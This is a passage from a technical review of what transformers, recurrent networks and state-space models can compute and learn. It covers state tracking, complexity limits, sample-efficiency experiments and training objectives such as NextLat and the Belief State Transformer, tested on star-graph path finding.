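The other positions finish at the same time. Position 7, for example, covers moves 6–7, then 4–7, then 1–7. Each layer doubles the stretch covered, so 8 moves take 3 layers, 100 moves take 7 and a million take 20. In the construction, one attention head reads the position's own list, another reads the earlier list, and the rest of the layer combines them.

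As with counting in parity, each position gets the correct state, here the ball's place, without computing it from the previous state. The three-layer network fails on a ninth move, because position 9 then covers only moves 2–9. The procedure is general, and would keep working if the network could add a layer whenever the length doubled.

A network can simulate some machines with even fewer layers. Liu and colleagues proved that a fixed number of layers is enough for inputs of any length if the machine breaks down into counters and memory units, though the network may have to be very wide. One attention layer is enough to run a counter, as in parity, or to find the most recent value written to a memory unit. Tracking a key that someone moves from a drawer to a box is a memory task if the text names each new location. The three cups example also breaks down into counters.

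### What each architecture can compute

The standard hard case is the A5 word problem. A5 is the set of 60 even permutations of five objects, which are the rearrangements that an even number of swaps can produce. The input is a sequence of these permutations, and the task is to find the single permutation that results from applying them in order. The running result is one of 60 possibilities, so it fits in six bits. Adding numbers modulo 60 also has 60 states, but a counter can do it, so the difficulty of A5 comes from the structure of the update rather than the size of the state.

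Researchers describe the difficulty of the A5 problem using two classes of problems, TC0 and NC1. TC0 contains the problems that circuits can solve with a fixed number of layers and a number of gates that grows at most polynomially with the input length. Each gate can check whether at least k of its inputs are on. In NC1 circuits, each gate takes at most two inputs, but the number of layers can grow with the logarithm of the input length. Every problem in TC0 is also in NC1. David Barrington proved in the 1980s that the A5 word problem is NC1-complete, which means every problem in NC1 can be converted into it.

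A transformer with a fixed number of layers and limited numerical precision can solve only problems in TC0, so it can't solve the A5 word problem at every length unless TC0 = NC1. Most researchers believe the two classes differ, but *Olmo Hybrid* (Merrill and colleagues) lists TC0 ≠ NC1 as a conjecture. That could change soon. *Reflections on the lower bound on Matrix Mult* (2026), a post on the blog Computational Complexity, reports that Anthropic and OpenAI both proved VP ≠ VNP, another famous separation between complexity classes.

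Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal (2024), in *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models*, proved the same limit for two well-known state-space models, S4 and Mamba. Both have a fixed-size state and apply the same update rule at every step, so those two properties together are not enough. The update has the form

h(t) = A(t) h(t−1) + B(t) x(t),

where A(t) and B(t) are matrices. Over many steps it produces long products of the A matrices. S4 uses the same matrix at every step, and Mamba uses diagonal matrices, which multiply entry by entry. Fixed-depth circuits can compute both kinds of product. The order of diagonal matrices in a product makes no difference, whereas the order of shuffles does.

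If A(t) can be any matrix that depends on the input, the limit no longer applies. A permutation of five objects can be written as a 5 × 5 matrix, so one layer can multiply the permutations together as they arrive. A one-layer nonlinear recurrent network can also solve the problem.

The recurrent layers in *Olmo Hybrid* fall between these designs. Apart from a decay factor, their matrix is I − c kkᵀ, where I leaves the state unchanged and k is a vector of length 1. If k is (1, −1)/√2 and c is 2, this matrix swaps two entries of the state. If c is 1, it replaces both with their average, so they can no longer be told apart. Merrill and colleagues raised the limit on c from 1 to 2 to allow negative multipliers.

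The pattern is reversed for retrieval. *Expressivity and Learnability of Sequence Models* (Bhattamishra, 2026) studies a task in which a model reads N symbols and must return the one at a given position. A one-layer transformer can do this with a size that grows only as a power of log N, while the width of a recurrent network or state-space model has to grow in proportion to N.

| Architecture | A5 word problem at every length | Retrieving any of N symbols |
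|---|---|---|
| Transformer with fixed depth | No, if TC0 ≠ NC1 | Yes |
| S4 and Mamba | No, if TC0 ≠ NC1 | Only with width proportional to N |
| Nonlinear recurrent network | Yes | Only with width proportional to N |
| State-space model with unrestricted input-dependent matrices | Yes | Only with width proportional to N |
| Hybrid of attention and recurrent layers that can swap | Yes | Yes |

The first column describes what one fixed network can compute for sequences of every possible length, in a single pass without written intermediate steps. For sequences of up to 100 permutations, seven layers are enough in principle even for A5, and large language models have dozens. The circuit limits alone therefore can't explain why a transformer fails on sequences slightly longer than those it trained on.

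### What training finds

Bhattamishra separates three reasons learning can fail. The architecture may be unable to represent a good solution, there may be too few examples to identify one, or finding one may take too much computation.

Parity shows how the last problem can arise even when the solution is tiny. There are only 128 machines with seven-bit descriptions, so a program could test all of them against the training data almost instantly. Gradient training instead adjusts a network's weights a little at a time, in whatever direction reduces the loss. If the only label is the parity of the whole string, a rule that ignores even one of the random bits does no better than chance, so partial progress barely reduces the loss. For larger rules, exhaustive search is impractical too. Goldberg and colleagues note that, under standard cryptographic conjectures, no efficient method can learn every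 rule that a reasonably small circuit can compute.

Experiments with transformers show a similar gap. Liu and colleagues obtained accurate transformers, including some for A5, but training was unstable, and accuracy sometimes fell as it continued. Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal found that transformers needed more layers for longer sequences even on a different 60-element problem that fixed-depth circuits can solve. Their experiment doesn't show whether transformers can't represent the fixed-depth solution or training fails to find it.

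Recurrent networks have the same loophole as NextLat, because their state can include the position. An update that flips the parity bit for the first 20 symbols and ignores all later ones fits every string of up to 20 bits. It needs around 40 states instead of two, so a learner biased toward simple rules would avoid it, but the architecture allows it.

The argument depends largely on whether training favours simple solutions. *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* argues that large networks tend towards them. Merrill and colleagues rely on this tendency when they recommend making architectures as expressive as is practical and leaving the choice of solution to training. Teoh and colleagues think transformers need additional pressure towards simple solutions.

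These positions differ less than they appear to, because what counts as simple depends on the network. To compute parity, a recurrent network can flip a bit with one small update, but a transformer needs far more layers for this than for counting. The same preference for simple solutions could therefore lead a recurrent network to the general algorithm and a transformer to the shortcut.

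## Recurrent networks and transformers compared on small training sets

If recurrent networks and transformers favour different solutions, they should need different numbers of training examples. *What they do when in doubt* (2020) gave an early hint of this by showing that LSTM-based networks learned to count, add and multiply by a constant from a single training example. Many rules fit a single example, so the rule a network learns is evidence of its inductive bias.

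Ebrahimi and colleagues tested the idea on a much larger scale, with more than 200,000 training runs. They measured how many examples each architecture needs before it can handle new sequences of the lengths it trained on.

### Measuring how many examples a network needs

The main task is modular addition. The network reads a list of numbers from 0 to m − 1 and must give the remainder when their sum is divided by m. With m = 2, this is parity. The running total modulo m takes only m values, so a small state is enough for a list of any length. In a second task, the network composes shuffles of five objects, where the order of the inputs matters and the running result can take 120 values.

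The team trained networks with three kinds of labels. For the list 2, 1, 0, 3, 4 and m = 5, the running totals modulo m are 2, 3, 3, 1 and 0.

| Supervision | What the network must output |
|---|---|
| Outcome only | 0, after reading the whole list |
| Written-out steps (chain of thought) | 2, 3, 3, 1, 0, after reading the whole list |
| Aligned labels | 2 on reading the 2, then 3 on reading the 1, and so on |

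The experiments also varied the list lengths in the training set. In the "fixed" setting, every list has the maximum length L. In the "uniform" setting, every length from 2 to L is equally likely. In the "short-to-long" setting, the training set starts with lists of two numbers and includes longer lists only after the shorter ones run out.

For each combination, a search finds N*, the smallest number of training examples that is enough. A training set passes if at least one of 15 runs (three learning rates with five random seeds each) reaches a very low loss on unseen lists. The search tries a smaller set after a pass and a larger one after a failure, up to about 16 million examples. Because only one run has to succeed, a typical run may need more than N* examples.

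The transformer has six layers. The recurrent networks, an LSTM and a "Dense-SSM", have one layer each. The Dense-SSM is a state-space model that multiplies its state by an unrestricted matrix determined by the current input.

### Addition modulo 5

These are the values of N* for addition modulo 5 with uniform lengths:

| Network and supervision | Lists of up to 5 numbers | Lists of up to 20 numbers |
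|---|---|---|
| Transformer, written-out steps | 148 | 1,700 |
| Transformer, aligned labels | 671 | 2 million |
| LSTM, written-out steps | 2,000 | 68,100 |
| LSTM, aligned labels | 153 | 80 |
| Dense-SSM, written-out steps | 1,500 | Not learned |
| Dense-SSM, aligned labels | 24 | 10 |

With aligned labels, recurrent networks need fewer examples when lists are longer, while the transformer needs about 3,000 times as many. This is consistent with recurrent networks learning one update and reusing it at every step. Each labelled step shows how one running total and one input combine, and there are only 5 × 5 = 25 such combinations. By a standard calculation, it takes about 95 random steps on average to see all 25, which is about 27 lists when the average length is 3.5 and about 9 when it is 11. The Dense-SSM needed 24 and 10 lists, about as many as it takes to see every entry of the addition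 table at least once.

The transformer does much better when it generates the steps after the input, because it can then use its own earlier outputs. It only has to combine the previous running total with the next input to produce each new one. With aligned labels, it must compute every total within a single pass. Under the best supervision for each architecture, the transformer needed 1,700 examples, the LSTM 80 and the Dense-SSM 10.

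Aligned labels make the task much easier, however, because they give the network the minimal belief state at every step. The network still has to learn how to update that state, but not what to track. Training on outcomes alone is a better test of whether compression leads a network to the right state by itself.

The recurrent networks learned parity from far fewer examples than the transformer. With lists of up to 30 bits and only the final parity as a label, the LSTM needed 54 examples and the Dense-SSM 70. The transformer needed 549 for lists of up to 10 bits and failed at 20 bits and above. But this advantage didn't extend to large state spaces, where a recurrent network can fail to learn the right update even though it can represent it. With only the final answer as a label, the LSTM failed for every modulus of 20 or more, even on lists of at most five numbers. The Dense-SSM succeeded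 up to modulus 50 on those short lists, needing 15,600 examples at that modulus, but failed at modulus 50 on lists of up to 10.

### Learning long sequences from short ones

The short-to-long results show most clearly what each architecture learns from its examples. The training set contains only the shortest lists, but the network must handle every length up to the limit.

For addition modulo 15 with at most five numbers, there are 225 lists of two numbers, 3,375 of three and 50,625 of four, or 54,225 in total. Transformers needed about 54,300 examples with written-out steps and about 55,000 with aligned labels. So they failed until the training set contained some lists of five numbers, even when it already included nearly all the shorter ones. The same calculation matches their results for other moduli. For modulus 50, there are about 6.4 million lists of two to four numbers, and the transformer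 with written-out steps needed 6.4 million examples.

The Dense-SSM with aligned labels needed 228 examples for the same task. When the limit rose to 20 numbers, it needed 225, which is the number of entries in the addition table modulo 15. It learned to add 20 numbers from a training set of mostly pairs. The LSTM needed more examples, but still only 1,500 for lists of up to five numbers and 5,200 for lists of up to 20.

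Short lists also helped recurrent networks learn the update from outcomes alone. For parity up to 30 bits, N* fell from 54 to 16 for the LSTM and from 70 to 12 for the Dense-SSM. Training on the parity of long random strings gives almost no partial credit, but there are only four two-bit strings, and a network that has learned them can reuse the same flip on longer strings.

### The sharing factor

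To measure how much the lengths help one another, Ebrahimi and colleagues defined the sharing factor

κ = (N*(2) + N*(3) + … + N*(L)) / N*(joint).

Here N*(n) is the number of examples a separate network needs to learn length n alone, and N*(joint) is the number one network needs to learn all the lengths together.

Suppose that separate networks need 20, 30 and 50 examples for lengths 2, 3 and 4, or 100 in total. If one network can learn all three lengths from 25 examples, κ is 4, and each example helps the network learn several lengths. If it needs 100, κ is 1, and learning the lengths together saves no examples. If it needs 400, κ is 0.25, and training one network on the mixture takes more examples than training three separate networks.

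For addition modulo 5 with up to 10 numbers, the transformer with written-out steps had a κ of 0.28. It needed about 30 examples to learn lists of exactly five numbers, and about 30 for lists of exactly ten. At that rate, nine separate networks, one for each length, would need about 270 examples in total, but a single network for all nine lengths needed 1,100. With the other kinds of labels, the transformer's κ was about 1 or lower.

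The recurrent networks had κ far above 1 when trained with aligned labels or with outcomes alone. With aligned labels, for example, the LSTM needed 95 examples to learn length five alone and 70 to learn length ten alone, but only 107 to learn every length up to ten. If the other lengths need similar numbers of examples, κ is around 7. With written-out steps, the recurrent networks' κ fell to about 1. Mamba, whose update is more restricted, had a slightly higher κ than the transformer in two of the three formats, but a far lower one than the LSTM and the Dense-SSM. The results for shuffles of five objects followed the same pattern.

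Ebrahimi and colleagues conclude that transformers learn a separate solution for each length. That is plausible, but κ counts examples and doesn't measure what a network computes. In the written-out format, a transformer has to find the next input number each time it writes a new total. That input is always n positions back if every list has n numbers, but if the lengths vary, the network must work out how far back to look. A transformer could therefore share its addition rule across all lengths and still have a low κ, because finding the right input is harder in the mixture.

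The aligned format doesn't have this addressing problem, since each input is at the current position. The transformer still needed far more examples there for mixed lengths than for a fixed length (2 million against 9,200 for lists of 20), so addressing can't be the whole explanation.

High κ coincided with length generalisation. The team measured accuracy at twice the longest training length, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Transformers never scored above 0.04. With aligned labels, the recurrent networks scored 1 or close to it in nearly every setting, although the LSTM's score dropped sharply for large moduli when it trained on the shortest lists. With written-out steps, the same recurrent networks scored at most 0.18.

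The link between learning lengths jointly and extrapolating to new ones is based on only a few architectures and three formats. It is also not very surprising, because a network that applies one rule at every step will do both. But architecture alone doesn't determine whether a network extrapolates, since moving the labels was enough to take the LSTM from perfect extrapolation to none.

### Recurrent networks that lose track

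Counting is a useful comparison because it also has a simple reusable step. In *Language Models Need Inductive Biases to Count Inductively*, Chang and Bisk (2024) trained networks to output the running count for sequences of up to 50 identical symbols, then tested them on sequences of 51 to 100. Some training sequences started at a higher number, such as 45, so that training covered the words for larger numbers. The study limited the range of counts rather than the number of examples.

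A one-layer LSTM scored 100% on the unseen counts and on every variation tested. The transformers' accuracy depended heavily on how they represented positions. With rotary position embeddings, a common method in current language models, a four-layer transformer reached 98.9% in its best run. With four other methods, the best runs reached between 46% and 84%. The rotary version failed when the test sequences were four times as long as the training sequences.

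The position methods ranked differently on counting modulo 10. The rotary transformer couldn't fit even its training data, while transformers using two other methods generalised perfectly. Chang and Bisk attribute this success to a shortcut that doesn't involve counting. Because all the symbols in this task are identical, a network can find the first one, subtract its position from the current position, and take the remainder. This works on longer sequences but would fail if other symbols came in between.

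Newer recurrent networks did worse than the old ones. On counting modulo 10, neither Mamba nor RWKV, another recurrent design that trains in parallel, scored above 17% on longer sequences, where guessing gives about 10%. A fixed-size state and a reused update were again not enough to count reliably at those lengths. Chang and Bisk suspect that the restrictions that allow parallel training caused the poor results.

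*Rethinking State Tracking in Recurrent Models Through Error Control Dynamics* (Chung, Choi and Kim, 2026) identifies a more specific problem, which affects even linear updates that can represent the task. Suppose a network represents "even" by 1 and "odd" by −1. Two flips should leave the state unchanged. If their combined effect is linear plus a constant, h → ah + b, it must have a = 1 and b = 0 to map 1 to 1 and −1 to −1. A state that has drifted to 1.1 will therefore still be at 1.1 after two flips, and later errors will add to the drift.

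A nonlinear update can correct errors in the state. For example, under the rule h → −tanh(2h), the state alternates between about 0.96 and −0.96. If the state is 0.1 too close to zero, the error shrinks to about 0.02 after one step and below 0.004 after two. Chung and colleagues prove that a linear update, in any number of dimensions, can't both preserve every state exactly and shrink the errors that would make one state look like another.

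They then trained 13 recurrent designs on sequences of up to 60 steps and measured how many steps each could process while staying at least 90% accurate. On shuffles of three objects, the two nonlinear networks reached 1,000 steps, the longest length tested. Most linear ones reached no more than 200, including Gated DeltaNet, the kind of layer used in Olmo Hybrid. One linear design with a gate that depends on the input reached 1,000 steps when it had two layers, so an update without error correction can still be accurate enough over long sequences.

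Ebrahimi and colleagues tested the Dense-SSM, which has a linear update, only up to twice its training length. Its perfect scores at those lengths are good evidence that it learned the right update, but they don't show that it could apply that update for thousands of steps.

### Recognising formal languages

A formal language is a set of strings defined by a rule, such as all strings with an odd number of ones. In *Training Neural Networks as Recognizers of Formal Languages*, Butoi, Khalighinejad and colleagues (2025) trained a simple recurrent network, an LSTM and a transformer to decide whether a string belongs to a language, and compared them on 18 languages. Each training set had 10,000 strings of up to 40 symbols, and the test strings had up to 500.

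All the networks had five layers and about 64,000 parameters, so differences in depth and size don't complicate the comparison as they do in others. On 15 of the 18 languages, one of the recurrent networks had the highest average accuracy. On parity, where guessing gives 50%, the LSTM averaged 90%, the simple recurrent network 71% and the transformer 56%. On arithmetic modulo 5 with addition, subtraction and multiplication, the LSTM averaged 98%, the simple recurrent network 100% and the transformer 69%.

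The three exceptions are informative:

| Language | What the network has to check | Transformer | Simple recurrent network | LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | The string starts with a 1 | 98% | 80% | 94% |
| Even Pairs | The first and last symbols match | 99% | 60% | 83% |
| Majority | There are more ones than zeros | 97% | 90% | 95% |

The advantage of recurrent networks depends on whether a task needs repeated changes to the belief state, not just on how small that state is. The minimal belief state is a single bit for First and little more for Even Pairs, where a network only has to store the first and latest symbols. But a transformer can attend directly to the first symbol, whereas a recurrent network has to learn to carry it unchanged through hundreds of updates.

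Butoi and colleagues also ran a version that used strings of up to 80 symbols to choose between models and decide when to stop training. They reported the best of 40 runs. All three architectures reached 100% on First and Even Pairs, so the recurrent networks could represent the solutions but had failed to find them reliably. On parity, both recurrent networks reached 100%, but the transformer's best run reached only 60%.

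These rankings can depend on the details of a task. In an earlier study by Delétang and colleagues, networks produced an output string instead of accepting or rejecting the input. Recurrent networks excelled on Even Pairs in that study, while transformers struggled. Transformers did poorly on parity in both studies.

### When the history cannot be compressed

Belief states help explain the weak results of recurrent networks with written-out steps. With aligned labels, the minimal belief state after reading 20 numbers modulo 5 is just the current total, which takes about 2.3 bits to store. If the network still has to write out all 20 running totals, its minimal belief state is the entire input history, because each input is the difference between two neighbouring totals. Storing that history takes about 46 bits, and the requirement grows with the length of the list.

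Ebrahimi and colleagues attribute the recurrent networks' difficulty to limited memory. But the LSTM's state has 768 numbers, which should be more than enough to hold 46 bits. The networks more likely have trouble learning to store the list and read it back in order. *Anatomy of Associative Recall in Fixed-State Recurrences* (2026) supports this distinction between memory capacity and learning. It traces one apparent limit on recall to gaps in the training data, and conjectures that such limits generally have this cause when the information fits in the state. If the information doesn't fit, more training can't remove the limit.

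In-context learning requires the state to hold more information. In *In-Context Language Learning*, Akyürek, Wang and colleagues (2024) generated random machines with 4 to 12 states and showed a network 10 to 20 strings from one of them. The network had to predict each next symbol for machines that weren't in its training data. A machine's current state takes little memory to store, but the network isn't given the machine's rules, so a belief state must also include everything the strings so far have revealed about those rules.

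In this comparison, transformers did better than all the recurrent networks at every training set size, from 150 examples to 40,000. Most of the recurrent networks did worse than a simple program that counts which symbols have followed the last few, unless they had a lot of training data.

The team found that transformers had learned something similar to the counting program. Some attention heads attended to whatever had followed earlier occurrences of the last two symbols. When the team added this lookup to two recurrent-style networks and trained them on 2,500 examples, the share of valid predictions rose from 80% to 94% for one and from 53% to 95% for the other. The plain transformer scored 93%.

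The transformer did better than the recurrent networks here by looking up local patterns, so its success doesn't show that it inferred the hidden machine. On a scale from 0 for identical predictions to 1 for completely different ones, its predictions were 0.16 from those of a small network that receives only the counts, and 0.36 from the true probabilities. Looking up local patterns would not help with parity, where the last few symbols carry no information about the answer.

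The earlier point that a hybrid language model's recurrent state isn't an addressable memory comes from a direct test. *What Attention Recalls and Recurrence Controls in Hybrid Language Models* describes saving a model's attention memory and recurrent state after it reads a text, then keeping only one of them when asking about the text.

Merrill and colleagues trained a transformer, a linear recurrent network and a hybrid on small tasks that test state tracking and recall, separately and together. The transformer's accuracy on state tracking fell quickly as the number of updates grew, while the other two stayed nearly perfect. On recall from a long list of bits, the recurrent network's accuracy fell and the other two stayed perfect. Only the hybrid stayed accurate on the combined task, which requires following swaps between several pointers and then looking up the bit that one of them points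 to.

### Depth, size and the choice of tasks

Ebrahimi and colleagues compared a six-layer transformer with one-layer recurrent networks, so differences in depth or size could have affected their results. Size probably doesn't explain the gap between the transformer and the LSTM, since each has about 4.7 million weights in its main layers. An LSTM one third as wide also gave similar results, needing 70 examples for addition modulo 5 with aligned labels and up to 20 numbers, compared with 80 for the full-width LSTM.

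The six-layer transformer is also deep enough to represent a solution. Five layers are enough for 30 steps with the doubling construction described earlier, and modular addition can use the counting method, which needs fewer layers. Reducing the transformer to two layers made the aligned task harder, and the two-layer model failed on lists of up to 20 numbers modulo 5 even with the largest training set.

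In *Recurrent Looped Transformer*, Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026) split a fixed total of eight layers between an ordinary transformer part and a recurrent part that receives its own final state from the previous token. On swaps of five objects, at eight times the training length, the best split reached 97% accuracy, compared with less than 1% for an ordinary eight-layer transformer. A computation path that grows with the sequence therefore greatly improved accuracy without extra layers.

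The narrow range of architectures is a bigger limitation. Ebrahimi and colleagues got most of their results from one transformer design based on GPT-2, a language model from 2019. They repeated the sharing-factor experiments with designs based on the newer Llama 3 and Pythia models, which use rotary position embeddings, and found similar patterns. But these were also small six-layer networks, trained from scratch on the same tasks. A large language model starts a new task with skills from its earlier training, and these experiments don't measure how those skills change the number of examples it needs.

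The tasks were also chosen to isolate state tracking. Their rules are exact, they contain no irrelevant text, and the right state is known in advance. Ordinary text doesn't have labels for the hidden state after every word, so the strongest results for recurrent networks rely on information that a language model usually lacks. Real text also mixes state tracking with recall, which favours attention.

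Merrill and colleagues made the closest comparison on real text. They trained a 7-billion-parameter hybrid to match an existing transformer, Olmo 3, except that they replaced three quarters of the attention layers with recurrent ones. The hybrid reached the transformer's accuracy on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, with 49% fewer training tokens. However, the full run used up to 6 trillion tokens, so it tested efficiency with abundant data, not learning from a small dataset. It is also unclear how much of the gain came from better state tracking. Better state tracking should help with code, which requires following the values of variables, but after the main phase of training the hybrid scored 17.1 on code and the transformer 19.6. The hybrid moved slightly ahead, 32.9 to 32.1, only after a further training phase on selected data.

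## Training transformers to compress their history

Recurrent networks have to compress their history, and the Belief State Transformer and NextLat use training objectives that encourage transformers to do the same. NextLat leaves the transformer itself unchanged, so comparing it with ordinary next-token training isolates the effect of compression more cleanly than comparing two architectures.

### How NextLat trains a transformer

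NextLat adds two losses to ordinary next-token training. Both use the latent dynamics model, a three-layer network that takes the hidden state h(t) and the next token x(t+1) and outputs a correction. Adding this correction to h(t) gives ĥ(t+1), a prediction of the next hidden state.

The main added loss is a regression loss that measures how far ĥ(t+1) is from the actual h(t+1). Teoh and colleagues use a version that is quadratic for small errors and linear for large ones, so a few large errors don't dominate training.

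Training could shrink this gap by making h(t) more informative or by making h(t+1) easier to predict. At the extreme, the second option leads to collapse, where every hidden state is the same vector. To guard against this, NextLat stops the gradient through h(t+1), treating it as a fixed target, so the regression loss changes the weights only through the prediction ĥ(t+1). The next-token loss already rules out complete collapse, since identical states would predict tokens badly. But Teoh and colleagues found that stopping the gradient was still essential for high accuracy on two of their tasks, the star graph and Countdown.

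In the XOR example, the regression loss pushes the transformer to include x1 in h1. The stopped gradient keeps the loss from directly pushing the transformer to remove anything from h2. So the loss mainly trains earlier states to hold more, and any reduction in their content must happen indirectly, for example because a small dynamics model works best with simple states.

The other added loss is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the next-token probabilities that the output head computes from h(t+1) and those it computes from ĥ(t+1). The divergence is zero when the two distributions are equal and grows as they differ more. If the real state gives two tokens probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 and the predicted state gives each 0.5, the divergence is about 0.53 bits. This loss penalises errors in the predicted vector according to how much they change the model's predictions.

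The total is a weighted sum:

loss = next-token loss + a × regression loss + b × KL loss,

where a and b are 1 in most of the experiments. The dynamics model can also run for several steps, taking its own predicted state and the next true token as input each time. The number of steps is the horizon d. The belief-state theorem needs only d = 1, and longer horizons just provide more training signal. After training, the dynamics model can be thrown away, and the transformer generates text as usual.

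### What a hidden-state target adds

Teoh and colleagues claim that NextLat learns more from each example because a hidden state contains more information than a single token. In the two-state example, the probability of another 1 after a first 1 is 0.644, but each training sequence shows only a 1 or a 0 at that point. Estimating the probability with a standard error of 0.01 takes about 2,300 sequences. But the hidden state h(t+1) determines the model's probabilities for every possible value of x(t+2). It also has to help predict h(t+2), so information about later tokens can pass back from state to state.

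The target comes from the model itself, so it adds no new data and can carry only what the model has already learned at the later position. But it is less noisy than a single sampled token.

Teoh (2026), in *Multi-Token Prediction Done Right*, works out this trade-off for multi-token prediction. Let p be the probabilities that an extra output head gives for a token two steps ahead. Let q be the model's ordinary next-token probabilities for the same token, computed one position later, and let x be the token that actually came, written as a 1 for that token and 0 for all others. The training signal for the extra head is proportional to

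p − x = (p − q) + (q − x).

Suppose there are two possible tokens, with p = (0.5, 0.5) and q = (0.9, 0.1). If the less likely token comes up, x = (0, 1), and training moves the head towards that token. The p − q part still moves it towards (0.9, 0.1). The q − x part averages to zero over many examples and only adds noise if q is accurate, but if q is wrong, dropping that part makes the extra head copy the mistake.

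Teoh removed the q − x part from the signal that reaches the extra heads and the transformer. This improved next-token prediction and accuracy on standard benchmarks at every model size tested, from 167 million to 1.2 billion parameters. These models don't predict hidden states, so less noisy targets can help even without pressure to form a belief state.

### The star graph

*The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction* (Bachmann and Nagarajan, 2024) introduced the best-known test of these objectives, a path-finding puzzle on star graphs. A star graph has a start node in the centre and several arms of equal length. The model reads a shuffled list of the graph's edges, followed by the start node and a goal at the end of one arm. It must then write out the path from start to goal. G(5, 5) is a graph with five arms in which each path has five nodes, including the start.

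Suppose the two arms are 7→3→9→4 and 7→5→2→8, and the goal is 8. The path is easy to find by working backwards, because only 2 leads to 8, only 5 leads to 2, and only 7 leads to 5. The answer is 7, 5, 2, 8.

In next-token training, the model sees the correct path so far each time it predicts a node:

| Path so far | Correct next node | How a model can find it |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 5 | Trace the path back from the goal |
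| 7, 5 | 2 | Look up the only edge that leads out of 5 |
| 7, 5, 2 | 8 | Look up the only edge that leads out of 2 |

Models learn the lookup quickly, and it works for every node except the first one after the start. Bachmann and Nagarajan call it the "Clever Hans cheat", after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its trainer's unintended cues. Once a model can predict the later nodes without using the goal, training on them no longer helps it learn to trace a path. It has to learn the entire backward trace from one label per graph, the first node after the start.

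Bachmann and Nagarajan trained models on 200,000 graphs with node labels drawn from 100 numbers. The models fitted the training graphs perfectly, but on new graphs of the same shape they did no better than choosing an arm at random. When given a random first step, the models nearly always followed that arm to its end, whether or not it led to the goal. Models that had to write the path in reverse learned the task easily, because each step then only requires a lookup.

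Mamba failed as well, so a fixed-size recurrent state alone doesn't solve the problem.

### The connection to parity

Hu and colleagues prove that, once a model has learned the lookup, the remaining task is at least as hard as parity. Their proof turns a string of bits into a star graph with two arms. The start node, 0, leads to nodes 1 and −1. Each bit then determines the next pair of edges. If bit i is 0, node i leads to i + 1 and node −i leads to −(i + 1). If bit i is 1, the edges cross, so i leads to −(i + 1) and −i leads to i + 1.

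For the bits 1, 0, 1, this gives the arms

0 → 1 → −2 → −3 → 4

0 → −1 → 2 → 3 → −4.

The goal is always the positive end node, here 4. Each 1 in the string flips the sign, so the first step toward the goal is to node 1 if the number of ones is even and to node −1 if it is odd. A network that finds the correct first step in every star graph can therefore compute parity, which is hard to learn by gradient training when the strings are long.

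The theorem covers specially labelled graphs, but the experiments use random labels. The theorem also explains the failures on long arms better than those on short ones. A path with five nodes corresponds to the parity of only three bits, which networks learn easily, yet next-token training also fails on G(5, 5).

Frydenlund (2024), in *The Mystery of the Pathological Path-Star Task for Language Models*, reproduced the failure and then asked models for only the first step. They still failed, although there were no later nodes to look up. The lookup therefore harms learning by using up the labels that could have taught models to trace the path, rather than by interfering directly with learning the first step.

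### How the Belief State Transformer solves it

The Belief State Transformer restores the lost labels by predicting the token before a suffix. In the example with goal 8, when the prefix ends at the start node and the suffix is 8, the token to predict is 2. When the suffix is 2, 8, it is 5. Each prediction trains the model on one step of the backward trace.

Hu and colleagues tested the model on G(2, 5), G(5, 5) and G(2, 20), and it solved all three. The suffix was empty at test time, so the backward encoder provided no information about the path. Next-token training did no better than random guessing. A model that predicted the whole path at once, without seeing any earlier nodes, solved G(2, 5) but not the two larger graphs.

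Removing either the previous-token objective or the backward encoder reduced accuracy to chance. The step-by-step training described above requires both, since without the backward encoder the model has no information about which suffix it is working back from.

Hu and colleagues also trained small networks, called probes, to predict the future nodes of a path from the model's hidden state. The probes could predict every node from the Belief State Transformer's hidden state, but not from an ordinary transformer's. During training, nodes near the end of the path became predictable first, as expected if the model learns to trace backwards from the goal. So the model did form a state that contains the whole path, but the objective also gave it a label for every backward step. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether the model succeeded because of the belief state or the extra labels.

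### NextLat with 200,000 graphs

Teoh and colleagues used the original, harder version of the task, with 200,000 fixed graphs and 100 possible labels. NextLat solved close to 100% of new graphs for G(2, 10), G(5, 5) and G(7, 7). The Belief State Transformer solved the first two but began to fail on G(7, 7). Multi-token prediction, including the joint version by Ahn and colleagues, failed on at least one shape, even though it predicted far enough ahead to reach the goal from the start.

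Teoh and colleagues put the difference from the earlier Belief State Transformer results down to the training data:

| | Hu and colleagues | Teoh and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Possible node labels | 50 | 100 |
| Training graphs | 8 million | 200,000 |
| Shapes tested | G(2, 5), G(5, 5), G(2, 20) | G(2, 10), G(5, 5), G(7, 7) |
| Belief State Transformer | Solves all three | Begins to fail on G(7, 7) |

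They describe the earlier study as generating new graphs for every batch, but Hu and colleagues report 100 passes over 8 million generated graphs. That is still 40 times as many as the 200,000 graphs in the smaller dataset. The larger dataset also uses fewer labels, which widens the gap in how often each edge appears. A G(5, 5) graph has 20 edges, so a given ordered pair of labels appears as an edge about 400 times in the smaller dataset and about 65,000 times in the larger one. It is also easier to memorise the first step for 200,000 graphs than for 8 million.

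The two sets of results are consistent. G(5, 5) is the only graph shape tested in both studies, and the Belief State Transformer solved it in both. The new result is that the Belief State Transformer struggles with a larger graph when data is limited, while NextLat doesn't.

NextLat also made Mamba much more accurate on G(5, 5). Mamba already has a fixed-size memory, so the gain can't come simply from adding one.

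### Solving star graphs without a belief-state objective

Other training methods solve star graphs without guaranteeing a belief state. *Predicting the Order of Upcoming Tokens Improves Language Modeling* (Zuhri, Fuadi and Aji, 2025) trains a transformer to predict the next token and to rank tokens by how soon they will next appear. At the start node in the earlier example, the target ranks 5 first, then 2, then 8, so the first position also receives information about the rest of the path.

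This objective doesn't force a transformer to form a belief state on the three-bit XOR source. Averaged over the possible continuations, the target after the first bit gives 0 and 1 equal weight whatever x1 is, so a constant h1 is still optimal. Yet a transformer trained with this objective on 300,000 graphs solved every test graph of shape G(5, 5), while multi-token prediction with four heads reached 19.5%. The task was easier than NextLat's version because it had only 30 possible labels, but the result shows that a transformer can solve G(5, 5) from a few hundred thousand graphs without a belief-state objective.

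Even models trained with ordinary next-token prediction can learn to solve small star graphs if the training examples change. In *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration*, Frydenlund (2025) did this by hiding some of the earlier path nodes, mixing arms of different lengths, or using nodes partway along the arm as goals. Each change gives the model shorter traces to learn from. The experiments used 100 million freshly generated graphs, so they don't show that these changes would work with limited data, and all the methods did worse as the graphs grew.

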